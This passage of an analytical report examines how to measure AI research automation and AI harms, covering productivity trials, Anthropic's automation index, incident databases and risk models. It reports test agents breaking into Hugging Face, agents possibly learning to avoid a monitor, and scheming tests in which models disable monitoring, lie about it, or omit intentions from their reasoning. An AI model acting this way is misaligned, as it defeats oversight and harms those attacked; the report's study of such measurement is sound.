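Anthropic says the eightfold growth in lines of code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, and concludes from this growth that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's total output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion.

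The effect of additional code on a company's output depends on the value of each line. In a simple model, economists often assume that if one input grows by a factor of g while the others stay fixed, output grows by a factor of g^s, where s is the input's share in production. With eight times as much code and a share of one third, output doubles (8^(1/3) = 2). With a share of one half, it grows by a factor of 2.8. But if AI systems need twice as many lines to do the same thing, the company has only four times as much useful code, and with a share of one third its output grows by about 60%.

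Some of the extra work is also worth less than it appears. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that greatly reduced one type of error at Anthropic, and the engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic saved four years of salary only if it would otherwise have paid someone to do the work, but it presents the fixes as work that would not have happened without AI. This suggests that nobody had thought they were worth that much.

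In a March 2026 poll of 130 people in Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had already found an earlier staff survey, in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, to be weak evidence about risk. It criticised the sample size, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them, and noted that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately.

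In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which experienced open-source developers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Afterward, the developers estimated that AI had cut their working time by about 20%. A survey of these developers would have recorded high adoption and a gain in productivity while AI was slowing them down.

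That trial tested tools that are now old, and METR (2026) has since tried to repeat it. The follow-up began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had taken part in the first trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect, but METR considers the estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved.

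The main reason is that developers had come to depend on AI. Some refused to join a trial in which they would have to do half their work without it. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI, and one developer finished none of the tasks for which METR had ruled out AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave people less reason to put up with the inconvenience. Some developers let an AI agent run while they worked on something else, so it was unclear how long a task had taken.

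A trial can miss a large effect of AI if developers keep some tasks out of it. Suppose a developer has seven tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and three that take twenty hours each by hand but two with AI. AI cuts her total working time from 74 hours to 20, but if she keeps the three long tasks out of the trial, the researchers will find no effect. METR believes this kind of selection affected only a minority of tasks and developers, but those are probably the ones AI helps most.

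An 18% cut in working time means a developer completes about 1.2 times as many tasks per hour, far below the fourfold gain in Anthropic's poll and the eightfold growth in its code. The trial doesn't refute Anthropic's figures, because the people, tools and dates all differ. But it shows that high use is compatible with almost any effect on output, and that the effect becomes harder to measure as use spreads, because fewer people are willing to work without AI for comparison.

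METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, and trials that assign each developer to work either always or never with AI. Mogensen and Stockton report that Ajeya Cotra would like AI companies to run randomised trials when they introduce new products internally. For example, a company could give a new model to a random half of its teams a month early, which no outsider can do.

### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

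In September 2026, Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index, which covers more than code. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index rates Anthropic's research and development work on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4, it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The share of work at AL4 rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

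The scale comes from Epoch AI, which has also listed the tasks involved in AI research. Economists who study automation usually rely on O*NET, an American database of about 1,000 jobs and their tasks, but its descriptions are too broad to track a single field such as AI research.

Anthropic used its own models to rate the work from internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work carries risk and that there is no standard method. AL3 and AL4 differ in whether direction was "close", which a rater has to judge from whatever people happened to write down.

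Small errors at the boundary between AL3 and AL4 matter because so much work lies just below it. If 26% of the work is at AL4 and more than 90% is at AL3 or above, then at least 64% is at AL3. If the rater wrongly promoted one in ten of the tasks that belonged at AL3, about 7 of the 26 percentage points would be a mistake. This could not explain the whole rise from 1% unless the rater also became much more likely to rate work at AL4 between February and August, as a newer model might. Anthropic could test for this by having the same model rate the records from both months, and by having people outside the company rate a sample without knowing the date.

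Alongside the index, Anthropic reported that in August about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform, and that a monitoring system blocked about one in 47,000 of their decisions. The number of agents measures use fairly directly. The blocking rate is much harder to interpret, since it could fall because the agents behave better, because the monitor has become less strict, or because the agents have learned to avoid whatever triggers it.

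### Code that no person has checked

Cotra would rather track the fraction of pull requests that AI systems have both mostly written and mostly reviewed than the share of code written by AI, which she thinks is the wrong measure. A pull request is a proposed change to a shared codebase that someone else normally has to approve. As long as a person reads every change, people control what goes into the product even if AI writes the code. They largely lose that control when AI also does the reviewing.

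Separate figures for writing and reviewing are not enough to calculate the fraction of changes that AI both writes and reviews. If AI writes 80% of changes and reviews 50%, it could do both for 30% to 50% of them. At 30%, people review only AI-written changes, whereas at 50% they review all the human-written changes and fewer AI-written ones.

The proposal also needs a precise rule for "mostly reviewed". An automated Claude reviewer already reads every proposed change at Anthropic, so if a reading by AI were enough, Cotra's fraction would equal the share of changes that AI writes, even if an engineer reviewed each one afterwards. A stricter rule could count only changes that no person opened before the merge. The company's software can log this, and a sceptic and a pessimist would get the same count from the log. The company would also need to publish the time engineers spent reviewing, because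 an engineer who opened a change and approved it after two seconds would still count as a reviewer.

Cotra also wants to know how much authority companies give AI systems over larger decisions in practice. This is closer to what people worry about, but logs don't record it.

### What AI companies could report

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research, and rate how feasible each would be to collect and how sensitive to share. Companies hold nearly all the data needed for these metrics. The table shows five of the more feasible ones.

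| Metric | Possible sign of automation | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing costs as a share of R&D spending | The share rises | High | Moderate |
| How the company divides its computation | More goes to AI agents working inside the company | Moderate to high | High |
| Number of AI researchers | The number falls | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
| Lists of what AI systems may do without approval | The lists grow | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
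| Staff surveys on productivity | Reported gains rise | High | Low |

The share of R&D spending that goes to computing, which Chan and colleagues call the capital share, is probably the easiest indicator to define. Accountants already record R&D spending for budgets and taxes, and tax law provides a fairly standard definition of it. If a company spends $6 billion on computing for research and $4 billion on staff and everything else, its capital share is 60%. If AI systems replace enough people to cut the $4 billion by a third, the share rises to 69%. It also rises to 69% if the price of computing goes up by half and nobody loses their job. A reader would need chip prices, and preferably the number of staff, to tell which had happened.

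Chan and colleagues suggest comparing how much computation a company uses to run AI systems for its own staff with how much it uses to run them for customers. Both amounts grow when the company grows, so a rise in the ratio of internal to customer use is better evidence of automation than a rise in internal use alone. The data are hard to collect because the company would have to label every job on its chips as training, experiments, internal use or customer use. Outsiders can estimate the broad categories from spending, but not this level of detail.

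Outsiders can partly track how many researchers an AI company employs through public sites such as LinkedIn, but it's unclear whether progress in automation should raise or lower that number. Chan and colleagues expect that people may become more valuable while AI does most of the work and people are still needed for the rest. A company could therefore keep hiring researchers until it no longer needs any, so growing staff numbers are not proof that automation is a long way off.

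Permission lists record what a company allows AI systems to do, such as starting a training run or changing the code behind a live product. A change from "a person must approve" to "no approval needed" is easy to recognise. But the list will show more human control than there is if staff grant exceptions freely or approve whatever an AI system proposes.

All such measures may also miss the most important change. Suppose AI does 95% of the research work instantly and people do the remaining 5% at their old speed. Research can then go at most 20 times as fast as before. When AI takes over the last 5%, this limit disappears, but AI's measured share of the work rises by only five percentage points. Chan and colleagues warn of this problem and add that many of their metrics show automation only after it has happened.

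### What confidential reporting would cost

Companies have good reasons to keep some of these figures private. If a company published how it divides its computation, competitors could see how much it is investing in its next model. In 2024, many AI companies stopped disclosing how much computation their training runs used. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that governments collect the most sensitive metrics confidentially and perhaps publish totals for the whole industry.

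Industry totals do little to hide each company's figure when there are so few companies. If the average across three companies is 60% and two of them have already announced 80% and 50%, anyone can work out that the third reported 50%. Cotra makes the same objection to having an independent body publish anonymous averages.

A government agency could instead keep the figures to itself, as a central bank does with confidential information about banks. Cotra sees the appeal but would prefer the figures to be public. Researchers are still working out which indicators matter and how to read them, and she doubts that a small agency with few technical staff could do this quickly enough or persuade everyone else to act. She compares the situation to the start of COVID-19, and asks how governments could have brought in the necessary measures if nobody else had seen the infection data.

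Secrecy is especially damaging to an indicator meant to inform people who disagree. If an agency announces that automation has reached a worrying level but can't publish the figures, sceptics can't check the claim. Companies might also understate automation to avoid regulation, and competitors and academics can't catch errors in data they never see.

Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could hire outside organisations to collect the data by a standard method. The public could then see the method and the result without seeing the company's records. This would work well for the capital share, which an accountant could check much like any other figure in the accounts. It would work less well for judgements about how much AI contributed to a decision, because readers who distrust the rater would need to see the evidence, which companies most want to keep secret.

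## Indicators of harm from AI

AI companies keep most of the data on their own use of AI private, but the news sometimes reports harm that AI does to other people, and anyone can count those reports. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the AI institute's yearly report, cites one such count, the AI Incident Database, which recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. This 55% rise would mean that AI did 55% more harm only if the database captured the same share of harmful events in both years and the events were equally bad on average.

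### How events become counts

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a public archive that opened in 2020. According to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), it was modelled on the CVE programme, a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Anyone can submit a news article or other document, and human editors decide whether it describes a new incident. Several reports can describe the same incident. In 2024, the database had more than 3,000 reports on over 750 incidents.

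*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged event of harm or near harm that implicates an AI system. Editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without AI. It is an incident if a lawyer files a brief citing court cases that a chatbot made up, but normally not if the lawyer spots the mistake before filing. Near harm counts only if something outside the system prevented the harm. A robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power is an incident, while one that detects its own fault and shuts down usually is not. Editors do not independently verify each allegation.

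The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how the monitor uses software to sort news events. A news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. A small language model discards the groups that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) and unrelated events. The models then classify each article separately, and the event gets the most common label. Another model compares the event with similar ones already in the monitor to avoid counting it twice.

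The OECD monitor records many more incidents than AIID. It recorded 435 in January 2026 alone, more than AIID recorded in all of 2025.

The OECD changed its classification method in November 2024, which broke the series. It is reclassifying older events by the new method, which should repair the break. OECD's *Event Registry data* reports that the old classifier had a precision of 89% (the share of flagged items that really were incidents) and a recall of 90% (the share of real incidents it flagged). But 72% of the test examples were real incidents, which are rare in the news. The monitor now checks about 1,000 AI-related events a day and keeps between 10 and 30 (the OECD gives both figures). Suppose 10 of 1,000 events are real incidents, and a classifier catches nine of them but wrongly flags 2% of the other 990. It will flag about 20 false incidents along with the nine real ones, so its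 precision will be about 31%.

MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* describes a tracker that adds severity ratings to the incidents in AIID. A language model reads the reports on each incident and rates the harm from negligible to catastrophic in 13 categories, such as physical harm and financial loss. MIT says the model agrees with the consensus of human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other. The ratings are useful because a plain count gives a death the same weight as an embarrassing chatbot reply. But the tracker takes all its incidents from AIID, so a rise in its totals does not independently confirm a rise in AIID's. One incident can also appear in several categories, so adding the category totals together would count some incidents more than once.

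### What a 55% rise can mean

A harmful event enters a database only if someone notices the harm and AI's part in it, someone publishes a report, and an editor or classifier admits the report. The expected count is therefore

count = events × d × r × a

where d is the chance of detection, r is the chance that someone reports a detected event, and a is the chance of admission. The product of the three chances is the k of the proxy model.

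Suppose 1,165 harmful events happen every year. If d is 50%, r is 80% and a is 50%, the combined chance is 20% and the count is 233. If d then rises to 62% and a to 62.5%, the combined chance is 31% and the count is 361. These fairly small improvements would explain almost the entire rise from 2024 to 2025 with no increase in harmful events.

Nobody knows how likely a harmful event is to be recognized, reported and accepted into the AI Incident Database, and there are reasons to think this chance has changed. More people have heard of voice cloning, so fraud victims are more likely to suspect it. According to the database, its editors also accept or reject reports by a growing set of rules. But better fakes are harder to detect, and newspapers may lose interest in lawyers who cite nonexistent cases as such incidents become common. If the combined chance halved while harmful events tripled,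 the count would rise by 50%. A pessimist could therefore argue from the same figures that the database misses most of the growth in harm.

How likely a harm is to be reported also depends on its type. McGregor (2026), in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, points out that data on accidents help a company make safer products but also expose it to claims for damages. Companies share information about security problems more readily. A database could therefore contain a larger share of security breaches than of accidents, even if its editors treat both alike.

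The formula also leaves out false reports. If people become quicker to blame AI for a doctored photograph or a wrong decision, the number of alleged incidents will rise even if AI was not involved in the new cases.

Stanford HAI notes that the AI Incident Database's coverage favours English-language media and highly visible incidents. In March 2023, more than 99% of the database's reports were in English. These biases make it a poor guide to which countries suffer most from AI harms, though a constant bias would not distort the trend over time.

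Surveys avoid some of these problems because they ask people directly about incidents, including those no journalist noticed. In a survey of business leaders that Stanford's AI Index ran with McKinsey, 8% of organisations reported AI incidents in both 2024 and 2025. Among those that did, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%, which Stanford HAI describes as an increase, but the share with ten or more fell from 11% to 8%. The average number of incidents per affected organisation rose only from 4.1 to 4.2 if each range is counted at its midpoint and "ten or more" as ten. It fell from 5.2 to 5.0 if "ten or more" is counted as twenty.

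The survey shows no clear growth in incidents per organisation, while AIID's count rose by more than half. The comparison is rough, because few organisations in the sample reported any incidents and a company may never hear about harm its AI system does to others. A survey of companies also misses most of what fraudsters do with AI.

The OECD monitor also shows a sharp rise, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems because both databases depend heavily on the news, so both counts can rise when newspapers publish more about AI. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* instead analyses how coverage divides among 14 themes, such as child safety and cyberattacks. These shares measure media attention almost directly, but they can mislead readers about harm. If reports on one theme rise from 10 out of 100 to 12 out of 200, its share falls from 10% to 6% although there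 are more reports.

### One attack or 700?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. An analyst could count this as one attack, one victim or about 700 attackers. Counting attackers would give a figure for these few days that is almost twice the AI Incident Database's total for 2025.

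Under Atherton and McGregor's guide, a coordinated operation with common actors and a common objective can be one incident. Editors may also record part of it separately if that part has details useful to researchers, such as its own victim or date. The October 2026 version of the guide lists this among its additions and clarifications. If editors now split operations they would previously have recorded once, the count will rise without any change in what AI systems do. Publishing the number of operations separately from the number of their recorded parts would prevent this.

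The OECD monitor could split the Hugging Face attack for a different reason. It adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become separate events. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI and METR published reports on it on 26 August. Unless the software recognised the August articles as the same story, the monitor would have counted one attack as two incidents. Attacks that lead to investigations and lawsuits could therefore be counted more times than attacks that drop out of the news after a day.

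Delayed disclosure causes a different error. A breach of a portal for Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people, happened in June 2026 but wasn't made public until September. A chart made in August of June's incidents would have missed it. AIID's editors date an incident by when the harm occurred, so if they accept this breach as an AI incident, they will add it to June's count. The OECD monitor works from recent news, so it would probably count the breach in September.

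Recent months therefore tend to look safer in AIID than they were. Suppose 30 incidents happen every month, but only 60% become public within a month. The latest month will show 18, and a reader may think that incidents have fallen by 40%. Epidemiologists have the same problem with new infections and correct for it by "nowcasting". In the simplest version, they divide the latest count by the share of cases usually reported by then, which here gives 18 ÷ 0.6 = 30. McGregor considers nowcasting possible for AI incidents but very hard. Nowcasting works badly if companies start disclosing breaches faster or slower than before.

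Late reporting probably does not explain the rise from 233 to 362. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2025) gave 233 as the total for 2024, and the 2026 edition gives the same number. If the 2026 edition took that number from the earlier count, both years had about the same time for late reports to arrive.

### Tangible and intangible harm

People would agree more often on a count of observable harms. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) describes a framework that CSET developed while spending a year classifying about 100 AIID incidents. The framework requires an entity that suffers or could suffer harm, an AI system, and a direct link between the system's behaviour and the harm. It separates tangible harm, such as injury, financial loss and property damage, from intangible harm, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. An outsider can observe and verify tangible harm,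 but reasonable people often disagree about whether intangible harm occurred.

Researchers who classified AI incidents disagreed much less about tangible harm than about intangible harm, and they identified death most consistently. In one incident, a Scottish football club's AI camera was supposed to follow the ball but kept following a referee's bald head. Some people would call this a disappointment for viewers, while others might say that the fans or the referee suffered emotional distress.

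Whether a harm is tangible does not determine how serious it is. CSET's rules for AIID count scraped skin as tangible harm and deepfake pornography, which can ruin someone's life, as intangible harm. Tracking only tangible harm to avoid arguments would leave out much of what victims complain about. Many cases involve both kinds. For example, the Dutch tax authority relied on a risk model when it wrongly accused thousands of families of benefit fraud. The families fell into debt, which is a tangible harm, and immigrant families were treated unequally, which is an intangible one.

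CSET also separates harm that occurred from harm that could have occurred. This works fairly well when a car runs a red light, since the car hits a pedestrian, the pedestrian jumps clear, or nobody is there. CSET did not attempt the distinction for intangible harm in AIID because the reports were often too vague. A rising count of intangible harms may therefore include more and more cases in which nobody was harmed.

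An act can be easier to count than the harm it causes. The survey on fake intimate images that Bengio and colleagues cite used a yes-or-no question, so it did not have to measure an intangible injury such as distress. The same approach could work for discrimination, for example by counting the applications that a company rejected without a person reading them. People who disagree about how unfair the practice is could still agree on that number.

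### Who attributes the harm to AI?

Deaths, money lost and confirmed security breaches are closer to what people care about than a count of news stories. The totals are often reliable, but someone has to decide how much of each total to attribute to AI.

Even a count of deaths from AI can depend on a contested definition. Hoffmann and Frase include the two Boeing 737 Max crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, among harms that involved an algorithmic system. The number of deaths is not in dispute, but whether they count as AI deaths depends on the definition of AI, which Hoffmann and Frase deliberately leave open in their framework. A definition that covers automatic control software would include all 346, and one that requires machine learning might include none.

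The cause of a crash can also be unclear when the system is plainly AI. CSET's researchers count the death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving Uber in Arizona in 2018, because the car's AI had trouble recognising people who cross outside a crossing. They exclude the crash of a driverless metro train in Delhi, because staff had failed to set the brakes after maintenance. The US road-safety regulator avoids much of this argument about causes by requiring companies to report certain crashes if an automated driving system was on at any time in the thirty seconds before impact. This includes crashes that were entirely another driver's fault, but companies can check whether the system was on from a computer log.

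Money lost to fraud is harder to attribute to AI. A bank knows how much a customer transferred, but the customer may not know whether the voice on the phone was cloned. If the fraudster used a chatbot only to write a convincing email, there may be no evidence of it.

A change in attribution can look like a change in harm. Suppose total fraud losses rise from $10 billion to $12 billion, while the share investigators attribute to AI rises from 5% to 15%. Losses attributed to AI more than triple, from $0.5 billion to $1.8 billion, although total losses rise by only a fifth. The share may have risen because fraudsters switched to AI or because investigators started asking about it. Publishing total losses next to the losses attributed to AI would show how much the change in attribution could matter. If AI makes fraud much worse, total losses should eventually rise too, unless banks get better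 at stopping fraud.

The victim of a security breach can often confirm that someone broke in without knowing who or what did it. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. The recorded number of breaches by AI agents therefore depends on whether AI companies search their logs and publish what they find, so a company that searches carefully will look more dangerous than one that doesn't.

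### Jobs for young workers

Incident databases are badly suited to counting lost jobs. A company that decides not to hire a junior programmer creates no event for a journalist to report, and the programmer it would have hired never learns about the job. MIT warns that its tracker misses diffuse harms such as labour displacement.

Payroll data can show changes in employment. The Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, a company that processes wages for millions of workers. They found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Whether someone received wages in a given month is hardly open to interpretation. Deciding which jobs are "exposed" takes more judgement, but researchers can publish their list and check whether another list gives the same result.

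A gap of 19% does not mean that 19% of these young people lost their jobs. Employment in the exposed jobs would have to fall by 19% to produce the gap if employment in the comparison group stayed level, but by only 3% if the comparison group grew by 20% (0.97 ÷ 1.20 ≈ 0.81). The title of the 2026 update by Brynjolfsson and colleagues begins "No Widespread Displacement".

The main dispute is about why companies are hiring fewer beginners. AI may be doing work that beginners used to do. But the cause could also be that interest rates rose sharply in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, and that technology companies cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Software jobs are highly exposed to AI and were also vulnerable to these changes. A third possibility is that executives stopped hiring beginners because they expect AI to do the work soon, even if it can't yet.

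Comparing workers within the same company helps because a shock that hits all of its jobs equally cannot create a gap between them. An earlier version of the Stanford research made this comparison and still found a gap, which is good evidence against the simplest version of the interest-rate explanation. High interest rates could still have caused the gap if they made companies cancel long projects first and those projects employed many junior programmers.

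The rival explanations also make different predictions. If interest rates are the main cause, the gap should narrow some time after borrowing becomes cheaper. If AI is the main cause, the gap should grow fastest in the jobs where AI use grows fastest, whatever happens to interest rates. A sceptic and a pessimist could write down these predictions now and test them with the same payroll series.

### Which denominators would help

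Even a perfect count of harms would not show whether AI systems are becoming safer, because people are also using them more. McGregor recommends tracking harm and exposure separately. His example is self-driving cars, which are driving more miles while becoming safer per mile. If the death rate per mile halves while the miles quadruple, the number of deaths doubles. The rate is more useful for choosing a car, but planning emergency services depends more on the total.

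Aviation shows why it helps to measure harm relative to use. The AI Incident Database cites an 81-fold fall in air deaths per passenger mile since 1970. A plain count of deaths would show a much smaller improvement because people now fly much more.

User numbers are too crude a denominator for most AI harms. More specific ones would be better:

| Harm | Useful denominator | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|
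| Crashes of self-driving cars | Miles driven with the system on | Car companies |
| Court filings with invented cases | Filings that someone checked | Courts |
| Fraud with cloned voices | Fraud cases examined for cloning | Banks and police |
| Unauthorised actions by AI agents | Agent actions that someone monitored | AI companies |

Three of these denominators measure how much people checked. If a court checks 1,000 filings and finds 10 with invented cases, then checks 3,000 the next year and finds 30, the count has tripled but the rate is still 1%. The checked filings should be a random sample, because checking only suspicious ones would make the rate too high. Governments could start with their own use of AI. McGregor points out that they use AI extensively and have their own interest in learning about its failures.

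### Catastrophes that have not happened

No AI catastrophe, such as an AI-assisted pandemic that kills millions, has happened so far. Suppose such catastrophes happen independently at a constant average rate of λ per year. The probability of seeing none in n years is then e^(−λn). Statisticians often reject a rate if it would make the observed record less than 5% likely. Setting e^(−λn) equal to 0.05 gives λn ≈ 3, so n years without a catastrophe rule out only rates above about 3/n per year.

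About four years have passed since ChatGPT's release. That long without a catastrophe rules out rates above 0.75 per year, or one every sixteen months. Hardly anyone believes the rate is that high. Ruling out a rate of one per century in the same way would take 300 years without a catastrophe.

A record with no catastrophes slightly favours the sceptic over the pessimist. If the pessimist expects 0.1 catastrophes a year and the sceptic expects 0.001, the chance of four years without one is 67% on the pessimist's view and 99.6% on the sceptic's. After four such years, an observer who initially thought the two views equally likely should give the sceptic's view a probability of about 60%. Even this small shift is questionable for a catastrophe that kills everyone, because nobody would be left to observe any other record.

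Assuming a constant rate also favours the sceptic, since AI systems are becoming more capable. Suppose the rate doubles every year. If it was r in the first year, the total over four years is r + 2r + 4r + 8r = 15r, and a clean record only rules out values of r above 0.2. The rate in the fifth year is 16r, so the record would be compatible with up to 3.2 expected catastrophes in that year. Forecasts of catastrophe therefore have to rely mostly on other evidence.

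Counting something other than years can make the bound much tighter. The same formula applies to miles, so a fleet of self-driving cars that covers 300 million miles without a death probably has a death rate below one per 100 million miles. A large fleet can drive that far in a few years because its cars drive at the same time. A million AI agents running safely for a year may not count as a million years of experience, however, because the formula assumes that failures are independent. Copies of the same model can fail together, as about 700 agents did in the attack on Hugging Face.

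## Indicator sets built on a theory of AI risk

There is no record of past AI catastrophes to learn from, so anyone who wants early warning of one has to start with an account of how it would happen. An account in which criminals use AI models to write malware leads naturally to tests of malware writing, and one in which AI systems deceive their supervisors leads to tests of deception. Indicators chosen this way form a theory-led set.

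Analysts have built indicator sets around numerical risk models, a written scenario, tests for scheming and forecasts of catastrophe. All of these sets depend on judgements that a sceptic could reject, but they cover the dangers people most want to know about, which measures of data-centre power and business surveys mostly don't.

### From a test score to a sum of money

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe how to turn an AI model's benchmark score into an estimate of harm. They developed the method on cyberattacks and measure the harm in dollars. It has six steps:

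1. Choose scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success at each stage, and the damage from a successful attack.
3. Estimate these quantities for attackers who make little or no use of AI, mostly from past cases and statistics.
4. Choose key risk indicators, which are measurable quantities that serve as evidence about the level of a risk. At present these are mostly benchmarks.
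5. Ask experts how a given benchmark result would change each quantity in the scenario.
6. Combine the answers into an estimate of yearly harm.

Suppose 100 criminal groups each attempt five attacks a year. To succeed, a group has to enter a network (50% likely), write malware that evades the defences (40%) and collect a ransom (30%). The chance of doing all three is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 6%, so 500 attempts produce 30 successful attacks. If each one causes $2 million in damage, the yearly total is $60 million.

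A new AI model then solves a hard programming task. Experts think a model this good would let each group make eight attempts and raise the chance of writing suitable malware to 60%. Now 9% of 800 attempts succeed, and the damage is $144 million.

The experts' answers are the only link between the benchmark and the damage. In the cyber case, the interviewer names a task and asks how likely a crime group is to develop a certain piece of malware if that task is the hardest its AI model can solve more than nine times in ten. The experts answer for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, which gives a rough curve relating benchmark results to probabilities. When a company releases a new model, an analyst can look up its score on the curve without asking the experts again.

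Each expert answers alone, then discusses the answers with the others and may revise their own. The experts give a best guess and the lowest and highest plausible values. A computer then repeatedly draws random values from these ranges and calculates the damage each time, producing a spread of possible figures.

This can take experts up to a month of part-time work for one scenario, so Murray and colleagues also asked an AI model to answer as five invented cybersecurity specialists. Its answers closely followed those of one of two groups of human experts. The human reviewers seem to have paid attention. When the researchers secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities that one expert was reviewing, he objected to all three.

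A sceptic and a pessimist would record the same benchmark score, but they may draw very different curves. If the sceptic thinks the new model would raise attempts only to six and the malware probability only to 50%, the estimated damage is $90 million instead of $144 million. They can still see that they disagree about malware and the number of attempts, and look for evidence on both.

The estimates can also be shown to be wrong, which is an advantage over a vague warning. Murray and colleagues accept that consistent yearly figures showing no change in damage would be strong evidence against a model that predicted a tenfold rise. One of their scenarios predicts many more ransomware attacks per attacker once AI models reach the top of the BountyBench benchmark. They expect the increase to be large enough for security firms to notice. Even then, it would be hard to say how much of the increase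 was due to AI, because AI capability and attack methods are changing at the same time.

### Grading events against AI 2027

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of the next few years. In the scenario, AI agents are clumsy and unreliable in 2025, then take over more and more of the research at a fictional American company. AI systems kill almost everyone in one ending, while in the other people slow AI development and keep control.

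A detailed scenario can serve as a set of indicators, because readers can compare each prediction with what happened. Numerical predictions are fairly easy to grade. If the scenario predicts that a benchmark score will rise from 40% to 80% in a year and it rises to 70%, progress has been 75% of the predicted pace (30 points instead of 40). At that pace, an event that the scenario places two years after its start would take two years and eight months.

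Other predictions, such as that companies will find AI agents useful but unreliable, need a grader's judgement, because almost any product is useful to some companies and unreliable for others. The grader also has to decide how much each prediction counts. If ten predictions about computing power and one about deception count equally, a good average will mostly reflect the ones about computing power.

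The larger difficulty is that the early part of *AI 2027* could come true without making its endings much more likely. Someone who expects AI to become a profitable and harmless industry also expects better benchmark scores and larger data centres. The steps that a sceptic finds implausible, such as AI systems secretly working against their developers, come later. A high grade for the 2025 predictions is therefore good evidence that the authors understood the pace of AI development, but much weaker evidence that they understood the danger.

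### Judging whether a model schemes

Researchers test for those later steps directly when they test for scheming. An AI model schemes if it secretly pursues a goal that its developers don't share. In a typical test, researchers give a model a task and let it discover that its overseers plan to interfere, for example by replacing it. They then check whether it disables the monitoring or lies when asked what it did.

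Evaluators can tell from computer logs whether a model switched off a monitor, but whether it lied depends on how they define lying. Suppose a model makes a false statement to its overseer in 30 of 200 runs. In 18 of these, it had already read the correct information, and in 6 its written reasoning mentions hiding something. The rate of deception is 15% if any false statement counts, 9% if the model must know the statement is false, and 3% if it must state an intention to mislead. Under the strictest definition, a model that learned to leave its intentions out of its written reasoning would appear to become more honest.

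In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compare research on AI scheming with the experiments, mostly in the 1970s, that tested whether apes could learn language. They argue that the ape researchers attributed human traits to the animals too readily, relied too much on anecdotes and never stated a strong theory of what they were testing. They think research on scheming risks repeating these mistakes.

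A control group would answer part of this criticism. Researchers could put the same model in the same situation but remove the incentive to deceive. If the model makes false statements in 15% of runs with the incentive and 14% without it, most of those statements are probably ordinary mistakes. If the rate without the incentive is 1%, the word "deception" is much easier to defend.

Researchers who run these tests can reply that a single well-documented case is enough to refute the claim that AI models never do this, just as a single aircraft door coming off in flight is enough to start an investigation. They can also reply that the damage may not depend on what a model intends, since the July attack on Hugging Face was a break-in regardless of the agents' intentions.

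I find neither reply much help to someone who wants a series.

A single case shows that something can happen but not how often. The second reply is an argument for counting break-ins instead of schemes. Researchers can use the rate of judged scheming to support claims about a trend only if they keep the situations, the definition and the judges the same from one model to the next.

### Probabilities from AI models

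The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* is a dashboard that tracks AI models' estimates of the probability of various catastrophes, including ones caused by AI. Each week, several leading models search the web and submit probabilities with a short explanation and their main sources.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the most capable AI models now approach the accuracy of superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, on a test called ForecastBench. But a forecast can be scored only once the outcome is known, and a good record on such events, though encouraging, may not carry over to unprecedented catastrophes. A year without a catastrophe barely tests a forecast of 1%, because a short record without catastrophes rules out only very high rates.

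AIRO's figures are forecasts, so a rise in them does not mean anyone has observed more danger. If the forecast probability of an AI catastrophe goes from 1% to 2%, the cause may be new evidence or a greater weight on old evidence, or the institute may have replaced one of the models with a newer one that gives higher estimates.

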